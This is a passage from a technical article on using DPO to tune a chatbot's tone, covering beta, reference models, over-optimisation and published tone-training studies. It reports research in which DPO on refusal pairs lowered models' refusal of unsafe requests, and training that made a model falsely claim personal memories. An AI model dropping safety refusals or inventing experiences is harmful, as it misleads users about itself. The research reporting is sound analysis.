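Kruzhilov's results fit a threshold of about 0.0006. At that value the margin would stall at 51 nats for a beta of 0.1 and at 275 nats for a beta of 0.01. Below a beta of about 0.0012, even the first update would be weaker than the threshold. The two margins are idealised ceilings for a single pair, and those in the experiments were generally lower.

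Many developers never see this effect because they use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. A constant factor such as beta appears in both the gradient and the average, so it cancels. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation is nearly complete at ordinary betas of 0.01 to 0.2 and breaks down early in training only at around 0.00001 or below. The first update is therefore about the same size at every ordinary beta, but beta still changes how soon a pair stops influencing training.

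Beta's interaction with the learning rate also makes losses misleading. The loss depends only on the product $\beta m$, so a run with half the beta and twice the margin has the same loss. Kruzhilov trained the Qwen model with SGD at a beta of 0.01, then again with beta doubled and the learning rate halved. The validation losses were nearly identical, but the KL divergences from the reference differed about threefold, and scores on a test of general instruction-following differed by about 14 percentage points. In a similar comparison on another dataset, the KL divergences differed about tenfold. A developer who picks the beta with the lowest loss is therefore comparing numbers on different scales. Kruzhilov divides the loss by beta and subtracts a constant, which makes losses comparable without changing the best policy.

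Beta doesn't set a stopping point for training, either. Since the margin on a consistently labelled pair keeps growing, a second pass through the data moves the policy further at the same beta. OpenAI's guide recommends starting with a beta of around 1, but its brand-voice example used 0.1 and made only 100 updates. In a run that short, the learning rate and the number of steps may determine the change in tone before beta limits it.

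### A sweep on two 7B models

Liu and colleagues' 2024 study of reference policies included an early test of how beta affects quality. They trained a Mistral model and Tulu 2, each with 7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback at five values of beta. The score below is the model's length-adjusted win percentage on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares the model's answers to about 800 instructions with GPT-4's own. The ranking columns give the share of pairs in which the policy makes the chosen reply more likely than the rejected one.

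| Beta | Mistral score | Mistral ranking | Tulu 2 score | Tulu 2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before DPO) | 7.6 | 44% | 8.5 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 50% | 9.4 | 46% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51% | 10.0 | 48% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54% | 10.5 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 61% | 7.9 | 61% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70% | Degenerate text | 68% |

The best beta was 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2, well below the 0.1 used for comparable models. But the safe range was narrow. Halving the best value for Tulu 2 made it worse than it was before DPO, and halving the value again practically destroyed the model.

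The ranking columns show that the policy itself ranked more pairs correctly as beta fell, because a lower beta allows the large margins needed to overturn the reference's order. This did not make the replies better. The policy's ranking was best at a beta of 0.005, where both models wrote worse than at their best settings. The implicit reward ranked between 72% and 78% of pairs correctly at every beta, so the "accuracies" figure in a training log would have looked much the same.

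The probability of the token that ends a reply fell more than that of any other common token, and it fell further at lower betas. As a result, replies generally grew longer. Lowering beta to make a chatbot warmer may therefore also make it wordier.

Both models date from 2023, and the best beta differed even between them, so the result doesn't support recommending 0.01 in general. Later experiments still test much the same range of values.

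### When more change makes the model worse

The rise and fall in Liu and colleagues' scores is an example of over-optimisation, in which training keeps improving a measure of quality after quality itself has begun to decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judgement, trained a second, imperfect one on its labels, and tracked the first model's score as they trained the policy to maximise the second's.

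DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows a similar pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven betas and three losses, including DPO's. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. A curve that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF also fitted these win rates:

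$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. The curve peaks where $\log d=a/b-1$, and moving further from the reference beyond that point lowers the win rate.

With low betas, the models did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. Stopping early can therefore matter as much as choosing a good beta. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and began to get worse almost at once, while the largest was less prone to over-optimisation. Within each model size, the accuracy of the implicit reward did not predict how good the summaries were.

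A high beta keeps the model's change small but doesn't ensure that it is the right change. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in implicit reward reply length could explain. Length explained more at high betas than at low ones, and more in small models than in large ones. The high-beta models changed less overall, but more of their change followed the simplest feature. In tone data, simple features include emojis and exclamation marks, so a high beta might teach a chatbot to use these without making it much warmer. This is a guess extrapolated from summaries. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation in those experiments.

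### Letting beta vary

With a single beta, DPO treats obvious and doubtful pairs alike. Lee and colleagues' method, ε-DPO, adjusts beta for each pair during training. It estimates how the policy would rank the two replies at a slightly lower and a slightly higher beta by extrapolating from the policy's and reference model's token scores, which the loss already needs. The pair gets the lower beta if that would separate the replies more clearly, or the higher beta if that would.

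An earlier method, β-DPO, sets beta for a whole batch and raises it when the implicit reward margins are large. ε-DPO tends to do the opposite, raising beta on pairs with small margins. The methods differ because beta has two effects on training. β-DPO uses a high beta to limit how far the policy moves, while ε-DPO uses a high beta to train more strongly on pairs that the model does not clearly separate. On AlpacaEval 2, with Llama 3 8B, ordinary DPO scored 40.3, β-DPO 43.4 and ε-DPO 46.4.

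*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) gives the chosen and rejected replies separate betas to correct DPO's tendency to make rejected replies rarer faster than it makes chosen ones more common. The rejected reply keeps the ordinary beta, while the chosen reply's beta grows, up to double, as the policy comes to favour that reply. The paper compared AdaDPO with DPO at 16 combinations of learning rate and beta, a much better test than a single setting, and AdaDPO had the higher length-adjusted score in 13 of them. Its best score was 48.3, against 46.4 for DPO, with an uncertainty of about 1.8 points on each, so much of the benefit disappears once both methods are well tuned.

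Two other variations suit tone in principle. *Se-DPO* (2026) varies beta from token to token, and a smaller value lets the policy move further at that position. This could allow a loose limit on "I'm sorry" and a tight one on "ten working days", if the method could identify which tokens carry the tone. *MixDPO* (2026) lets the strength of preference vary across a population. That is more realistic for warmth, which some users care about a great deal and others barely notice.

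### Choosing a different reference

Most developers use a copy of the starting model, usually after SFT, as the reference. Liu and colleagues also tried stronger models. With a different reference, the margin may not start at zero, because the policy and the reference can disagree before training begins. Suppose the policy favours the curt reply by 20 nats, but a warmer reference favours the warm reply by 10. The margin then starts at −30 instead of 0, and at a beta of 0.1 the first gradient is almost twice as large as usual. The margin reaches zero only once the policy also favours the warm reply by 10 nats.

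The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score for each combination.

| Reference | Mistral trained | Tulu 2 trained |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 16.3 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.3 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.4 | 11.2 |

A stronger reference helped only when it came from a related family (Tulu 2 is built on Llama 2). Llama 3 70B was by far the strongest of the three models but a worse reference for Mistral than Mistral itself. With a suitable stronger reference, the best beta rose to 1, presumably because staying close to a better model is itself an improvement. A beta that works well for tone with one reference may therefore work poorly with another. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) extends the idea to several references, each with its own weight.

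TR-DPO updates the reference during training, by replacing it with the current policy at intervals or by gradually blending in the policy's weights. Each replacement resets the margin to zero. In the learner driver's pair, where a margin of 17 had weakened the push to 0.015, a reset would restore it to 0.05. The limit then applies to distance from a recent model rather than the original, so the total change can keep growing. Lee and colleagues found that TR-DPO moved further from the original model than ordinary DPO, and needed more KL divergence than ε-DPO for similar quality.

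HyPO, a method from Yuan and colleagues, keeps the reference but replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero wherever the reference favours the rejected reply. The training signal on those pairs then stays strong until the policy itself favours the chosen reply. If the label is wrong and the reference correctly favoured the rejected reply, HyPO also trains the policy more strongly on the error. On tone data with long, warm replies, it would ignore the reference on most pairs.

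The remaining option is to use no reference model. SimPO requires the chosen reply's average log-probability per token to exceed the rejected reply's by a set amount. ORPO adds a comparison of the two replies to ordinary SFT on the chosen one. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 and come from two papers with somewhat different setups.

| Method | Reference | Yuan and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
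|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Frozen | 40.9 | 40.3 |
| ε-DPO | Frozen, with beta set per pair | Not tested | 46.4 |
| TR-DPO | Updated | 46.7 | 43.5 |
| HyPO | Ignored on some pairs | 49.5 | Not tested |
| SimPO | None | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| ORPO | None | Not tested | 28.5 |

HyPO also used a stronger reference and an extra target margin, and without them its average lead over DPO fell by about half. SimPO's lead shows that training a good model doesn't require a reference, but these scores measure general improvement. A developer who wants to change only the tone needs to know what stayed the same, which AlpacaEval doesn't measure.

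Reference-free methods also need some other restraint. Liu and colleagues removed the reference from DPO's loss without replacing it, and the best Mistral model they trained this way scored 12.8, compared with 16.3 for DPO. Its replies were 3.6 times as long as the starting model's, while DPO's were 1.8 times as long. ORPO had outperformed an earlier DPO model trained at a beta of 0.1, but it scored 14.7 and lost to DPO at 0.01, so part of its reported advantage came from a poor choice of beta for DPO.

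## Where the limit on change fails

DPO can move a model far from its frozen reference. The loss reduces each preference pair to one number, the margin, and doesn't measure responses outside the training data, so it can keep falling while the model drifts. With some pairs, the reference instead limits the change the developer wants. Researchers have proposed fixes for these problems but have mostly tested them on tasks other than tone.

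### When both replies lose probability

The loss can fall while the chosen reply becomes less likely. Suppose training moves the log-probability of the warm reply to our learner driver from −60 to −63 nats and that of the curt reply from −40 to −60. The log-ratios are −3 and −20, so the margin is 17. The margin and the loss of 0.17 are the same as when the warm reply gained 5 nats, but the warm reply is now only a twentieth as likely as before training.

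Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. A fall in the probability of one exact wording matters little, since the chatbot would almost never have produced it anyway. But *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO also made chosen replies less likely on test pairs the model had not trained on, so the effect is not limited to wordings in the training data.

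The displacement is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good replies, such as "Oh no, bad luck!" in place of "I'm sorry". Razin and colleagues looked for harmful cases in a very simple setting, where a prompt contains a statement and the model gives a one-word reply to show whether it agrees. They ran SFT on the preferred words, then DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

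| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

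When the chosen and rejected words had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the chosen word, but when their meanings were similar, some of it went to words that meant the opposite.

The explanation lies in how a model picks its next word. It has a vector $W_z$ for each word $z$ and another vector for the text so far, and a word is more likely the better the two line up. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}}-W_{\text{rejected}}$. Any other word then gains or loses in proportion to

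$$\langle W_z,\;W_{\text{chosen}}-W_{\text{rejected}}\rangle,$$

plus a constant that is the same for all of them.

Suppose word vectors record only agreement and emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.5, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction (0.5, −1). That movement alone changes the score of "Never" by −1.75, "No" by −0.5 and "Yes" by +0.5. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. This happens because "Never" is the stronger refusal, so moving from "Never" to "No" is a step towards agreement, and "Yes" is further in that direction.

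Tone pairs can have this structure too. If the chosen replies contain a measured apology and the rejected ones a gushing apology, training further in the same direction would lead to no apology at all. This prediction from the theory still needs testing.

Razin and colleagues did find the effect in a more realistic task, teaching models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two replies per prompt from the model itself and preferred refusals to compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both replies were refusals. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts.

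### Similar pairs and the likelihood term

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. Write $H_w$ for the sum of these vectors over the tokens of the chosen reply, and $H_l$ for the sum over the rejected one. The score is

$$\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

In one experiment, researchers trained models on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher a subset's score, the more the probability of the chosen replies fell, and in the lowest-scoring subsets it rose. The number of edits separating the chosen and rejected replies did not predict the falls.

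High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected reply, so ordinary tone pairs, in which the preferred warm reply is longer, may be fairly safe. But the cleanest way to isolate tone is to match the two replies in length and content, which probably makes the model's internal representations of them more similar. Matching pairs to stop the model learning length may therefore make displacement worse. Computing the score takes only one pass over the data, so it is worth doing before training.

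Filtering by a length-adjusted version of the score worked well in the refusal experiments. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again.

The commoner repair is to add a likelihood term, which is simply the SFT loss on the chosen reply:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta m)-\gamma\log\pi(y_w\mid x).$$

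The two outcomes for the learner driver now have different losses. With $\gamma=1$, the second term is 55 if the warm reply gained probability and 63 if it lost some. This term also prevented the drop in the refusal experiments, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

At the start of training with a beta of 0.1, DPO gives the chosen reply's log-probability a gradient weight of 0.05, while the likelihood term at $\gamma=1$ gives it a weight of 1, which is 20 times as large. Training software often averages the likelihood term over tokens, which reduces its weight to 0.025 for a 40-token reply. The same $\gamma$ can therefore make training mostly SFT in one program and mostly DPO in another.

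### Labels that all point the same way

If the warm reply beats the curt one in every comparison, no finite margin is optimal at any beta. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace this to the Bradley–Terry model, in which a 100% preference requires an infinite gap in reward. The gap is still infinite after it is divided by a large beta, so the optimal policy never gives the curt reply, however strong the penalty for departing from the reference model.

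Even if only 80% of people prefer the warm reply, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that when the labels are unanimous, the policy overfits however strong the KL penalty is.

RLHF is less exposed to this problem because developers usually regularise its separate reward model. This keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty can limit how far the chatbot moves from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, so it needs another restraint. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues name early stopping as one option.

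Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the margin a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

At a beta of 0.1, the target margin is 5 nats. If the margin goes past that, the IPO loss pushes it back down, which DPO's loss on a single pair never does. For example, a reference model might give each of two replies half the time, with labels that always favour the first. IPO's best policy then gives the first reply 62% of the time at a beta of 1 and 99% at 0.1, while DPO's gives it 100% of the time at both.

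Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked this on toy problems with three or four options and no language model. In one problem with three options, they compared each pair once, and one option won both its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, the DPO policy always chose that option at every beta they tried, while the IPO policy stayed near the reference at high betas.

How far IPO's finite target can shift tone depends on beta. The curt reply to the learner driver starts 20 nats ahead of the warm one, so IPO needs a beta of 0.025 or lower for the warm reply to catch up. IPO's loss still depends only on the margin, so it doesn't prevent displacement, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too.

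### Replies and prompts outside the file

DPO compares the policy with the reference only on the replies in the file, so its loss may not reflect a new habit that RLHF's penalty would measure. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying the probabilities of both replies by the same number does not change the loss, because the number cancels. DPO and IPO therefore limit the ratio between the two replies' probabilities but not the policy as a whole.

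Suppose a model could give a warm, curt or rambling reply, but the preference pairs contain only warm and curt ones. If the loss is lowest when the warm reply is three times as likely as the curt one, a policy that is warm 75% of the time and curt 25% reaches that minimum, but so does one that is warm 3% of the time, curt 1% and rambling 96%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make the same point for IPO in an appendix, where infinitely many solutions are equally good.

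A model usually keeps its abilities on prompts outside the preference data because small changes to the weights leave most unrelated outputs roughly as they were, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, both DPO and IPO lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on the maths tests GSM8K and MATH.

Measuring the KL divergence properly would require the policy to generate text throughout training, which is the expense that DPO was designed to avoid. Jiang and colleagues instead mix in general data, adding two likelihood terms to a preference loss of their own:

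$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{SFT data}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big].$$

The first term keeps earlier example replies likely, and the second does the same for ordinary text. The three scores held up with these terms, and training no longer needed a frozen model. OpenAI had already used pretraining text in InstructGPT's training to recover benchmark scores that fell during PPO. But general data protects only the abilities it covers, and if its replies have a neutral tone, training on them will also make the chatbot's tone more neutral again.

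A per-token KL penalty is another way to avoid generating text. At each position in an existing reply, the policy and the reference both assign a probability to every possible next token, so software can compute the exact divergence there and add up the results:

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before position $t$. Unlike the margin, this sum registers probability that moves to words outside the pair. If the policy had begun to ramble, its distribution over the first few words would show it. The penalty still covers only the texts that the developer supplies, so protecting arithmetic would mean including some arithmetic. DPO also has token-level variants, such as TDPO, which Yuan and colleagues list among the attempts to reweight its training signal.

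### When the reference holds back a wanted change

Premature satisfaction occurs when the loss is already low before the policy prefers the chosen reply, so the reference restrains the model too much. HyPO, the repair by Yuan and colleagues, drops the reference term when the reference gives the rejected reply a higher probability. In the learner driver example, suppose the curt reply's lead has shrunk from 20 nats to 3. DPO's margin is then 17, and its push on the pair has faded to 0.015. HyPO leaves out the original 20-nat lead, so its margin is −3 and its push is 0.057, almost four times as strong. HyPO's push falls to 0.015 only when the warm reply is 17 nats ahead.

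Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and with HyPO, changing only the loss. The DPO model made the chosen reply more likely than the rejected one in 55.9% of evaluation pairs, and the HyPO model did so in 60.4%. HyPO's answers won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons with DPO's. HyPO also matched or beat the baselines on tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths. These gains are modest, but they required changing only one line of code.

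### Small divergences and reversed answers

Even a perfectly measured KL divergence wouldn't protect what users care about most, because it measures how much probability has moved and takes no account of what the words mean. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the correct answer is "no". If training raises the probability of "yes" from 5% to 95%, the divergence is

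$$0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 2.65\text{ nats}.$$

Raising the chance of opening with "I'm sorry" from 5% to 95% costs exactly the same.

A harmless change in tone can produce a much larger KL divergence from the reference model than a reversed answer does. If a warmer style shifts 100 independent word choices from an even split to 72% and 28%, each shift adds 0.1 nats, for a total of 10 nats. That is nearly four times the divergence produced by the dangerous "yes". A beta high enough to prevent the reversal would also prevent most of the change in tone.

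Averaging over prompts hides reversals further. If the answer flips on one prompt in a thousand and nothing else changes, the average divergence is under 0.003 nats. The divergence is also small when a rare reply becomes much more common. For example, raising the chance of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only 0.006 nats. A per-token penalty has the same weakness because it sums the same kind of divergence.

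### Penalising large ratios

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to stop a model exploiting errors in its implicit reward. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which can be written as

$$D_{\chi^2}=\frac12\left(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1\right).$$

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so chi-squared gives much more weight to a reply that has become a thousand times as likely. For the harmful reply whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, the chi-squared divergence is about 0.5, more than 80 times the KL divergence.

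If rewards range from 0 to 1 and beta is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a reply up to roughly 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to roughly 11 times.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example of four possible replies. In one version, the reference gives a decent reply 50% of the time, a poor one 40%, and two rare ones 5% each. One rare reply is excellent and the other is terrible, but neither occurs in the file, so the data can't show which is which. Suppose the model wrongly assigns the terrible reply a reward of 1, the decent one 0.5 and the others 0. At a beta of 0.1, DPO's best policy gives the terrible reply 94% of the time and the decent one 6%. With the chi-squared penalty, the figures are 26% and 72%. The example also shows displacement, because DPO makes the decent reply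 much rarer even though it was the best reply in the data.

The new method, χPO, needs only a small change to DPO's code. It replaces the logarithm of the ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, and clips extreme values. If the curt reply's probability stays the same, the warm reply then has to become only 15 times as likely to bring the loss down to 0.17, compared with 24 million times (17 nats) under DPO. If the warm reply's probability stays the same instead, the curt reply's log-probability still has to fall by 16 nats, so the penalty caps increases in a reply's probability but hardly limits decreases.

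Huang and colleagues prove that χPO performs nearly as well as any policy whose replies the data cover adequately, given enough pairs and a model able to represent the best policy. They also prove that DPO with a likelihood term has no such guarantee in general. The likelihood term did help in the refusal experiments, which is consistent with this proof because a method can fail in a constructed worst case and still work on ordinary data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes a different safeguard, an ensemble of small DPO-style models, each trained on a separate part of the data.

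A chi-squared penalty is awkward for tone. It falls hardest on a consistent change of style in long replies, because the probability ratios multiply along a reply. The 100 small changes of wording have a KL divergence of 10 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 24 million, compared with 8.5 for the reversed medical answer. The penalty is also no more sensitive to meaning than KL is.

### Comparing internal representations

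A penalty might reflect differences in meaning better if it compared the internal states of the policy and the reference model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, give the example of "Hi there", which differs from "Hit there" by one letter but is much closer in meaning to "Good morning to you". Their method, GANPO, adds a penalty for differences between the two models' final-layer states.

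These states have no simple probability formula, so GANPO can't compute a KL divergence between them. Instead, it trains two small networks called discriminators, one for chosen replies and one for rejected replies, to distinguish the policy's states from the reference's. The policy's training then includes a term that makes the two sets of states harder to tell apart.

Adding GANPO to existing preference methods improved AlpacaEval 2 scores across several models. It also made the models more robust to random sampling and unfamiliar data, with about the same performance on other tasks. But GANPO uses the model's internal states only on the replies in the preference file, so it doesn't directly protect the model's behaviour on other prompts. A warmer reply also produces different internal states from a curt one, and the penalty can't distinguish the differences the developer wanted from those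 they didn't.

### Repairs tried on tone

The experiments on these repairs mostly used refusals, summaries, toy problems or general instructions. Training for emotional support has also used the likelihood term, early stopping and general data. In *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first ran SFT on human-written support conversations, with 500 general instructions mixed in. They then had the model draft a reply, summarise the user's personality and feelings, and rewrite the draft to suit them. They used the draft as the rejected reply and the rewrite as the chosen one, and ran two rounds of DPO with a beta of 0.1, a likelihood term of weight 1 and early stopping.

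They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on five general benchmarks before and after training. The table shows two of these and the average of all five.

| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 60.9 | 54.9 |
| SFT on support conversations only | 71.9 | 54.8 | 50.9 |
| SFT with general instructions mixed in | 73.9 | 58.0 | 53.5 |
| After one round of DPO | 74.8 | 55.5 | 52.3 |
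| After two rounds of DPO | 73.5 | 55.5 | 52.1 |

The two SFT models appear to differ only in the 500 general instructions, so comparing them is a fair test of mixing in general data. SFT on support conversations alone lowered scores by 4 points on average, and adding the general instructions reduced the drop to 1.4. That is a large benefit from a small amount of data, though the result comes from one model.

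The DPO stage had no general data, and the model lost another 1.4 points over its two rounds, even with the likelihood term and early stopping. Ye and colleagues credit the model's remaining ability to low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. The table includes no model trained with DPO but without the likelihood term, so it is unclear how much the term helped. It may have mattered more in the second round, because the drafts and rewrites grew more alike as the model improved, and similar pairs are the most likely to cause displacement.

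## What models trained on tone pairs gained and lost

Developers who train tone with DPO usually get the tone they wanted. It is harder to find out what else changed, because most published studies tested little beyond the trait they were training. OpenAI's brand-voice example raised a friendliness score but included no test of accuracy. Seven other studies tested more, but their pairs mostly differed in more than tone, so it takes some care to work out what each model learned.

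### Empathy or relevance

In an early test, *EmPO* (Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 short conversations between people. In each dialogue, one person describes an experience and another responds, and the dialogue has one of 32 emotion labels. The chosen reply was the listener's actual reply. The rejected reply came from a different dialogue with the opposite label, so a story about disappointment might be paired with a reply to a story about being impressed. The researchers ran SFT on the dialogues first, then made three passes of DPO with beta at 0.05, drawing new rejected replies for each pass.

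Software measured empathy by rating each reply from 0 to 2 on emotional reactions, interpretations (showing an understanding of the feeling) and explorations (asking about it). The score is how far the ratings of the model's replies are from those of the listener's real replies, so lower is better.

| Zephyr-7B | Average distance | Emotional reactions | Explorations | Interpretations | Characters per reply |
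|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.055 | 1.120 | 1.441 | 0.603 | 152 |
| Untrained, kept brief | 0.786 | 1.090 | 0.660 | 0.613 | 75 |
| After SFT | 0.773 | 0.945 | 0.647 | 0.726 | 55 |
| After SFT and DPO | 0.701 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.796 | 63 |

DPO improved the average from 0.773 to 0.701, but all of the gain came from emotional reactions, and the other two measures got slightly worse. Keeping the untrained model's replies short had already brought its score from 1.055 to 0.786, which is three quarters of the total improvement.

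General knowledge hardly moved. The score on MMLU was 58.8% originally, 58.5% after SFT and 58.4% after DPO, and the differences were not significant.

It is less clear that the pairs taught empathy. Suppose the learner driver's story is labelled "disappointed". The chosen reply might be "Oh no, what did you fail on?" and the rejected one "Wow, how long has she been playing the violin?" People wrote both replies for the same collection, which avoids the differences between writers that affect many tone datasets. But the rejected reply is off topic, so a model could learn to avoid it without knowing anything about disappointment.

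The algebra for pairs with two writers applies here too. The reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid\text{this conversation})}{p(y\mid\text{conversations with the opposite emotion})}.$$

Suppose people respond with "What did you fail on?" to 2% of stories about failing a test and to 0.001% of stories of the opposite kind. The reward for that question is 7.6 nats. If they respond with "I'm sorry to hear that" to 10% of failed-test stories and 0.1% of the others, the reward for sympathy is 4.6 nats. The question has a higher reward because it fits this conversation and hardly any other. A vague "Oh, really?" fits both kinds of story equally well, so its reward is zero.

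The trained model's replies fit this account. SFT had left Zephyr with stock phrases, and its replies to the 2,540 test dialogues began with only 48 different words. After DPO they began with 256, compared with 370 for human replies. A measure of vocabulary specificity rose from 0.22 to 0.29, almost the human level of 0.30. The large gain in emotional reactions suggests that the contrast in emotion also mattered. Training with rejected replies from other dialogues with the same emotion would help separate the two explanations, but Sotolar and colleagues didn't try it.

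People with a background in psychology or social work rated 135 examples on four scales. They rated the untrained model higher than the DPO model on all four, by between 0.17 standard deviations (for naturalness) and 0.70 (for suiting the situation). Reply length probably explains much of this. When the untrained model kept its replies brief, the DPO model scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on suiting the situation and slightly lower on the other three scales. Most of the differences are not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

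The raters also gave the listeners' real replies in EmpatheticDialogues low marks for empathy, although the empathy software treats those replies as the ideal. The improvement to 0.701 therefore means that the model came closer to the way those listeners write.

### More human-like replies

Çalık and Akkus (2025), in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, built their pairs much as OpenAI did. They had Llama 3 70B answer each question twice, with one system prompt for natural conversation and another for formal, impersonal prose, and used the conversational answer as the chosen reply. They trained three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 10,884 such pairs, with beta at 0.1 and low-rank adaptation to limit the damage to other abilities.

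In 2,000 votes on which of two answers seemed more human, people picked the trained Llama and Qwen models' answers almost 90% of the time and the trained Mistral model's answers 80% of the time. The voters were mostly high-school students and generally not native English speakers. The votes don't show whether people liked those answers better, because they weren't asked.

The benchmark results were uneven. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain keyword.

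| Model | Change on IFEval | Average change on five other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −9.1 points | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −3.0 points | +0.36 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | −9.3 points | +1.07 |

The average score across the six tests changed minimally, as Çalık and Akkus say, but the score for following instructions fell by nine points. That drop would matter to most developers, and the results of the other five tests, which measure knowledge and reasoning, don't offset it. The training may have favoured a relaxed style over exact compliance, although the results don't establish the cause.

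The pairs most directly taught the model to stop saying that it has no personal experiences, a change that none of the six tests covers. In the paper's sample pair, the chosen reply falsely recalls advice "from my grandma", while the rejected one correctly explains that a language model has no personal experiences. Çalık and Akkus count the disappearance of such disclaimers as an improvement in style, but it also makes the model's statements about itself less accurate. A knowledge test with no questions on that subject would not detect the loss.

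Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, tried to define human-likeness before training for it. They used transcripts of Turing tests, in which a judge talks to a person and a chatbot and decides which is which. A language model listed the features that seemed to identify the person, and a simple statistical model then weighted the best 16. Brief, casual replies had the largest positive weight (1.37), followed by typos and uneven punctuation (0.71). Impatience had a smaller positive weight (0.26), and natural follow-up questions had a negative one (−0.43).

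A high score on this scale doesn't describe a warm chatbot. It describes somebody typing on a phone who would rather be elsewhere.

They used the score to rank conversations in which eight models played medical patients, then trained seven models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on the resulting 7,175 pairs. Beta was 0.1 again. In a test with 69 people playing the doctor, the trained 14-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 61.8% for seeming human, compared with 53.6% for the original and 34.3% for GPT-4o-mini. These are averages over all opponents, so they don't show how the trained model did against the original.

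The paper's abstract reports no effect on overall performance, but the only other tests were two emotional intelligence benchmarks. On one, the three smallest models gained 4 to 13 points and the larger ones lost 0.3 to 2.4. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't cover other abilities or safety.

### Less human-like replies

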